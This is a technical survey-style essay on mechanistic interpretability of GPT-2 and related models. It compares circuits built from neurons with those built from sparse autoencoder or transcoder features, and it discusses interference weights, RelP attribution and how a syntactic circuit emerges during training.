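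With only those 11 connections, the model picks the right name over 90% of the time, and with only a chain of three, it does so 86.7% of the time. The three connections run from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. As with A and B, testing the connections one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

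The results in the full model are puzzling, however. If each link affected the output only through the next, cutting one link would do as much damage as cutting two, but it does less. An accuracy of 31% is also worse than guessing between two names, so the damaged model must be biased towards the wrong one.

The test may also be too easy. When nothing reaches its queries and keys, head 10.7 attends equally to every token. If it lowered the score of every name it attended to, it would still favour "Alice", because "Bob" appears twice. A circuit could pass by counting names, without tracking who gave what to whom.

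Chen and Jin's group argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are all active when the model runs normally, but their experiments don't fully establish this. Setting more than 95% of the connections to zero gives the remaining components inputs they never normally receive, so a set of connections can be sufficient to produce a behaviour under these conditions without producing it in the intact model. Hanna and colleagues' 01 version keeps the inputs much closer to normal, but it leaves more of the model able to contribute to the behaviour.

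Different sets of connections can also belong to the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, some using tokens that were rare in the training data and others using common tokens. The circuits looked different, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to have picked different parts of the same redundant computation. It is unclear whether this explains the GPT-2 results, because the models, tasks and search methods differ.

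A given run of GPT-2 has only one complete list of direct contributions between neurons, but several subsets of that list may reproduce the same behaviour, so the choice of subset is ambiguous.

Testing a set of neurons also doesn't test the connections between them. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, as many studies do, can raise its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones. A group of GPT-2 neurons could therefore pass such a test even if most of the connections drawn between them were wrong.

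## Neurons or learned features as the units of the graph

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are suitable nodes for a graph of GPT-2. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so an edge between two of them may have no clear meaning even when it is calculated exactly. Some researchers therefore use features that a separate network learns from the model's activations, because most of these features seem to respond to one recognisable thing. Others object that learned features only approximate the model, so a graph of them leaves out whatever the approximation misses. A graph of neurons avoids this problem because the model itself computes with neurons.

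In *VISIT*, an early attempt to draw GPT-2 as a graph, Katz and Belinkov (2023) turned a single run of the model into a flow chart of attention heads, stream vectors and MLP neurons. They labelled each node with the token it promotes most under the logit lens and kept only the most active neurons in each layer. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one layer are labelled "Yamato" and "cities", and the layer's output is labelled "Tokyo".

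These charts contain no edges between neurons in different layers. Each neuron connects to its layer's output and then to the stream, so the chart shows what a neuron adds but not which later neurons respond to it. Keeping only the most active neurons also favours those that are active on most inputs. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium, at least one neuron ranks among the 100 most active in over 85% of cases, and some of these neurons promote function words that could not have been the right answer. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that less active neurons may matter too, and that they did not check their charts with interventions.

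### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It takes a vector **x**, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes thousands of feature activations. It then tries to rebuild **x** from them:

zᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

**x̂** = Σ zᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**

Like a neuron, each feature has an input vector **e**ᵢ and an output vector **d**ᵢ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

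A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict what the layer adds to the stream, so it can replace the layer.

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a post on LessWrong, uses autoencoders on the stream before each block of GPT-2 small. The method zeroes one feature at a time during a single run and records how much every feature in the next layer changes. It then links the largest effects into paths. On the text "Copyright (C", to which GPT-2 adds a closing bracket with 82.3% probability, the method finds four paths: one that seems to concern brackets, two that concern words starting with C, and one that concerns acronyms.

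The post then tests each path on a new sentence by zeroing the path's features and checking how the probabilities change. As a control, it zeroes the same number of other features in the same layers. The table shows the probability of the most likely next token.

| Path | End of the test sentence | Most likely token | Intact | Path removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | 0% | 39.2% |
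| C-words, first path | "a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| C-words, second path | "a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | 19.2% | 98.4% |

The results for brackets and acronyms look convincing, but removing the control features suppresses "NET" just as thoroughly as removing the C-word paths does. Other continuations offer some support for the first C-word path. Removing it lowers the probability of "iti" (as in "Citi") from 10.4% to zero, while removing its control lowers it by only 1.9 points. For the second path, removing the control lowers "iti" slightly more than removing the path does. Each path also has only one control, made up of the features with index number 0, and these may have been less active than the features in the path.

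In a harder test, removing every feature outside the graph turned GPT-2's output into nonsense. The post concludes from this that the graphs can't be complete circuits.

It is also unclear how much computation the edges represent. Because the stream is a running sum, removing a direction for brackets before block 5 also lowers the matching feature's activation before block 6, whether or not block 5 used that direction. The paths show how long information persists and where it appears or disappears, but explaining why requires looking inside the blocks.

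### Reading connections from a transcoder's weights

Transcoders do open up the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. If a feature in an early transcoder has activation z and output vector **d**, and a feature in a later one has input vector **e**, the direct contribution at the same token is

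z (**d** · **e**)

Only z depends on the text, so the dot product describes the connection in general. Matching GPT-2's arithmetic exactly also requires dividing by LayerNorm's Z.

The effect of one autoencoder feature on a later one has no fixed size when an MLP layer lies between them. The effect passes through 3,072 neurons, each with its own GELU, so it depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching may show that this feature activates a later one in a particular sentence, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

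The formula cV/Z already separates weights from activations for neurons, which is the property that makes transcoders useful here. A transcoder provides different units, which are active less often and may be easier to name. Layer 6 of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, while its transcoder has over 21,000 features. With transcoders of that size in every layer, there would be nearly 50 times as many possible pairs of units.

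To check whether the connections are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues randomly chose features in the ninth layer and tried to work out what each one detects without seeing any text that activates it. They could use the weights, trace which earlier features contributed at which position, and compare a feature's input vector with every token embedding. For one first-layer feature, the best-matching tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly the endings of Polish surnames.

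Feature 355 received contributions from features that match semicolons at the current token, and from features for years, surnames and opening brackets at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activate it most include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The match is good evidence that the graph can be read in at least one case, because the researchers could not have fitted their explanation to the examples.

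They also compared how easy the units are to interpret. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The test did not include neurons, so it doesn't measure how much easier features are to interpret than neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, using the greater-than task from Hanna and colleagues' study. They ranked the features of MLP 10's transcoder, and separately the layer's neurons, by how much their activations varied over 100 prompts with different start years, then kept only the top-ranked ones and zeroed the rest. A handful of features recovered most of GPT-2's performance, but it took many more neurons to do as well. Performance fell sharply when they included the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, and even the full transcoder did not match the original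 layer.

Part of this advantage may come from zeroing. A transcoder has a constant vector **b** that remains when its features are zeroed, and training can build the layer's average output into this vector. Zeroing nearly 3,000 neurons also removes their average outputs. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeroing them would make the comparison fairer.

The transcoders helped show what activates MLP 10, which the earlier work on neurons did not trace. The most variable MLP 10 features receive strong connections through head 9.1 from first-layer features that match two-digit numbers. These connections were visible in the weights alone, although only 100 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. But the method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why head 9.1 attends to the start year.

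### Interference weights

Because of superposition, some large weights between features reflect no useful connection. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines interference weights as virtual weights between interpretable components that are either irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Its example, the weight between "IN" and "utions", involves only tokens, so a poorly trained transcoder can't have caused it. GPT-2's neurons also connect through a narrow residual stream, so they should have interference weights too.

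The researchers rewrote their one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. They scored these weights in two ways. The first score, effectiveness, estimates how far the output probabilities would move without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(**a**)

Here **a** lists how much the virtual weight changes each token's score, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. Suppose a virtual weight raises one token's score by 0.1. If that token has a probability of 50%, the effectiveness is 0.00125. If its probability is 0.01%, the effectiveness is 2,500 times smaller, because the token remains very unlikely with or without the increase.

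The second score, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight increases the loss on average. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. This score comes closest to showing whether a weight is useful, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring it takes a lot of text.

Both scores correctly rule out the connection from "IN" to "utions", which is harmful and has an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size also moves "E", the correct ending of "ACETYLCHOLINE", up to second place. For a feature that detects Chinese text, however, the largest virtual weights were already the right ones.

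A weight can also mislead when another route cancels its effect. One feature is active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two routes together act like a constant. Someone reading only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

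In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no effect on the loss, and the most effective were all helpful. In between, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. Removing the least effective 85% of all weights raises the loss by 0.07, but removing 99% severely damages the model.

Even a perfect filter would leave a huge graph. Nearly half of the weights in a larger sample helped on average, which suggests tens of millions of useful connections in a tiny one-layer model. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights could preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. They suspect the choice of units is the problem and hope a better set would need fewer connections. They did not try the same analysis with neurons.

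Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much compute even at this scale, so larger models need a shortcut. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that many virtual weights connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens. Down-weighting connections between features that rarely activate together helped remove connections between unrelated features. One could apply the same correction to GPT-2's neurons after choosing a threshold for when a neuron counts as active.

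### Sparse circuits of neurons

The case for learned features rests partly on comparisons in which circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of features. Arora and colleagues argue that these comparisons were flawed because they took the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons", instead of the activations inside the layer.

Their main model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. These are gated, unlike GPT-2's. The task is to make a verb agree with its subject, for example by continuing "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Some sentences put other nouns between the subject and the verb. The researchers chose components using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 more.

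They judged a circuit by faithfulness and completeness. Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and let m₀ be its value when every candidate component has its average activation. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. Suppose that m is 4 in the full model and 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If m falls to 0.6 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. The circuit is then close to sufficient for the task, and the other neurons can do little of the task without it.

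Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis. In GPT-2, a neuron's output vector usually spreads over all 768 coordinates of the stream, so each coordinate holds about 1/768 of its squared length. Preserving one neuron's effect would therefore require most of the output coordinates but only one activation.

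The same roughly 100-fold difference appeared in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, important neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the model, while important output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments don't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

### How RelP estimates the edges

Choosing activations brought neurons close to autoencoder features, and a better attribution method, RelP (relevance patching), closed the remaining gap. RelP replaced Integrated Gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way. Integrated Gradients took ten backward passes and gave noisy estimates, while RelP needs one pass.

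RelP runs the model normally but treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants when it calculates gradients. For GPT-2, the corresponding rules would be:

| Step | Normal calculation | Part that RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (**x** − μ)/Z | Z |
| GELU | a Φ(a) | Φ(a) |
| Attention | Σ A**v** | The attention weights A |

Everything that remains is linear, so the contributions to a component add up to its output, apart from constant terms. (The multiplication in Llama's gated neurons would count every contribution twice, so the researchers halve the gradient there.)

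One can derive what this means for two GPT-2 neurons at the same token. With Z and Φ(a) constant, the edge from an upstream neuron with activation c to a downstream neuron with pre-activation a is

(cV/Z) × Φ(a)

This is the direct contribution multiplied by Φ(a), the fraction of the pre-activation a that GELU keeps. In the four-dimensional example, the direct contribution was 1.34 and the pre-activation 1.79, so the edge would be 1.34 × 0.96 = 1.29. Multiplying the activation by the ordinary gradient, with Z free to change, would give −0.30. RelP can also give a sensible answer where GELU is flat. At a = −0.75, the gradient of GELU is nearly zero, but Φ(a) is 0.23.

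Arora and colleagues measure how much an edge matters for the prediction by multiplying the upstream neuron's share of the downstream activation by the downstream neuron's contribution to the output. In the example, the upstream neuron supplies 75% of the downstream activation, so if the downstream neuron contributes 0.4 to the score, the edge receives 0.3.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. This circuit is as small as the best circuits of autoencoder features, even though those could include the autoencoder's error as an extra node. The final tests used the real model without any constants, so RelP's simplifications could make it select the wrong neurons but could not inflate the scores. However, only neurons were candidates for the circuit and all the attention heads kept working, so the result does not mean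 that 200 neurons can perform the task alone.

The evidence for the edges is weaker. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers calculated up to 500,000 edges per sentence and kept the strongest. They blocked gradients through the MLP layers in between, so an edge covers only direct routes and routes through attention heads. About 100,000 edges gave over 80% faithfulness, which was better than with Integrated Gradients. (They describe this as 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% of 500,000.)

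In this test, the researchers removed a neuron from the circuit if it lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and replaced the activations of the excluded neurons with averages, as before. This checks whether the edges help to choose the right neurons, but it doesn't cut individual connections between the neurons that remain. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that such a test can greatly overstate how well the selected edges work.

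RelP also misses some kinds of influence because it treats certain quantities as constants. It gives a neuron no credit for changing where a head attends, because it holds the attention weights constant. It would also give almost no credit to GPT-2 Medium's confidence neurons, which act mainly through LayerNorm's Z. On a benchmark that uses whole heads and MLP layers as components, RelP had the same average error, 0.08, as an ordinary gradient method, so its advantage may depend on the size of the components.

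### Following a circuit through training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) later applied RelP to neurons that are closer to GPT-2's. They followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten copies of Pythia-410m that started from different random weights. Pythia's neurons use GELU and have no gates, so sparse circuits in Pythia would suggest that gating is not what makes Llama's neurons sparse.

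The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but their circuits kept changing. At each stage, Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to account for at least half of the behaviour, both when they ablated those neurons and when they copied in their activations from a sentence with the opposite number. This count generally fell during training, though not steadily, while accuracy stayed about the same. In Pythia-1b it fell from 42 neurons to 21 and later rose to 41. In two of the smaller models it rose sharply after training became unstable.

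The heads also changed during training. In Pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the verb, but a head two layers below them later did most of this. Many of the same neurons remained important but began to act through the new head. None of the models had the same three leading heads early and late in training, so two models with the same ability can have quite different graphs. The graph of the released GPT-2 likewise comes from one particular training run.

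In the fully trained Pythia-1b, the researchers reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and are most active when it is plural. The head copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb, some toward the correct form and some away from it. Ablating the circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number produced 83% of the change that switching the whole sentence would produce.

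The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, with values of 73% and 82%, but failed on prompts with an adverb added at the end. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and left out a weaker second head and some neurons at the preposition, so they don't claim to have found the complete mechanism. They also left out the first MLP layer, which may be where the model first computes whether the subject is plural.

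### Whether a sparse circuit is readable

These results show that, on subject-verb agreement, circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of learned features. This answers the objection that circuits of neurons must be far larger. The 18 neurons in Pythia-1b show that people can also understand a small circuit, at least for a simple behaviour and after much manual work.

Arora and colleagues' other examples are harder to read. They traced how a version of Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons, after excluding 12 others by hand. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, which supports the labels. But these 23 neurons are less than a tenth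 of the full graph, and the researchers chose them because they looked readable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Automatic labels for neurons are often poor. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the most important neuron at the subject has a label that mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). After looking at the texts that activate it, the researchers concluded that it activates negatively on plural subjects in English. It seems to activate positively on plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese, though less cleanly. GPT-2's neurons have only small negative activations, so they shouldn't have a second meaning of this kind, but a single neuron can still activate positively on several unrelated things.

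Tests on a single task also partly avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns and to train stations. If no prompt mentions a station, the neuron looks like a plural detector and can serve as one in a circuit. The second meaning becomes a problem only in a graph meant to describe the model on all text, and the agreement circuits are not meant to do that.

Edges add to the difficulty. A graph with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 edges averages 100 outgoing edges per neuron, too many to follow by eye. Learned features don't solve this either, since Anthropic's one-layer model has millions of useful weights.

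Whether neurons or learned features make better units for GPT-2 remains open, since neither Arora and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues compared them in that model. Someone could run RelP on both the neurons and the transcoder features of GPT-2 small, using the same tasks and replacing everything outside each circuit with its average. It would also be easy to repeat Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test with neurons included, which would show whether people can say what the units in each circuit detect.
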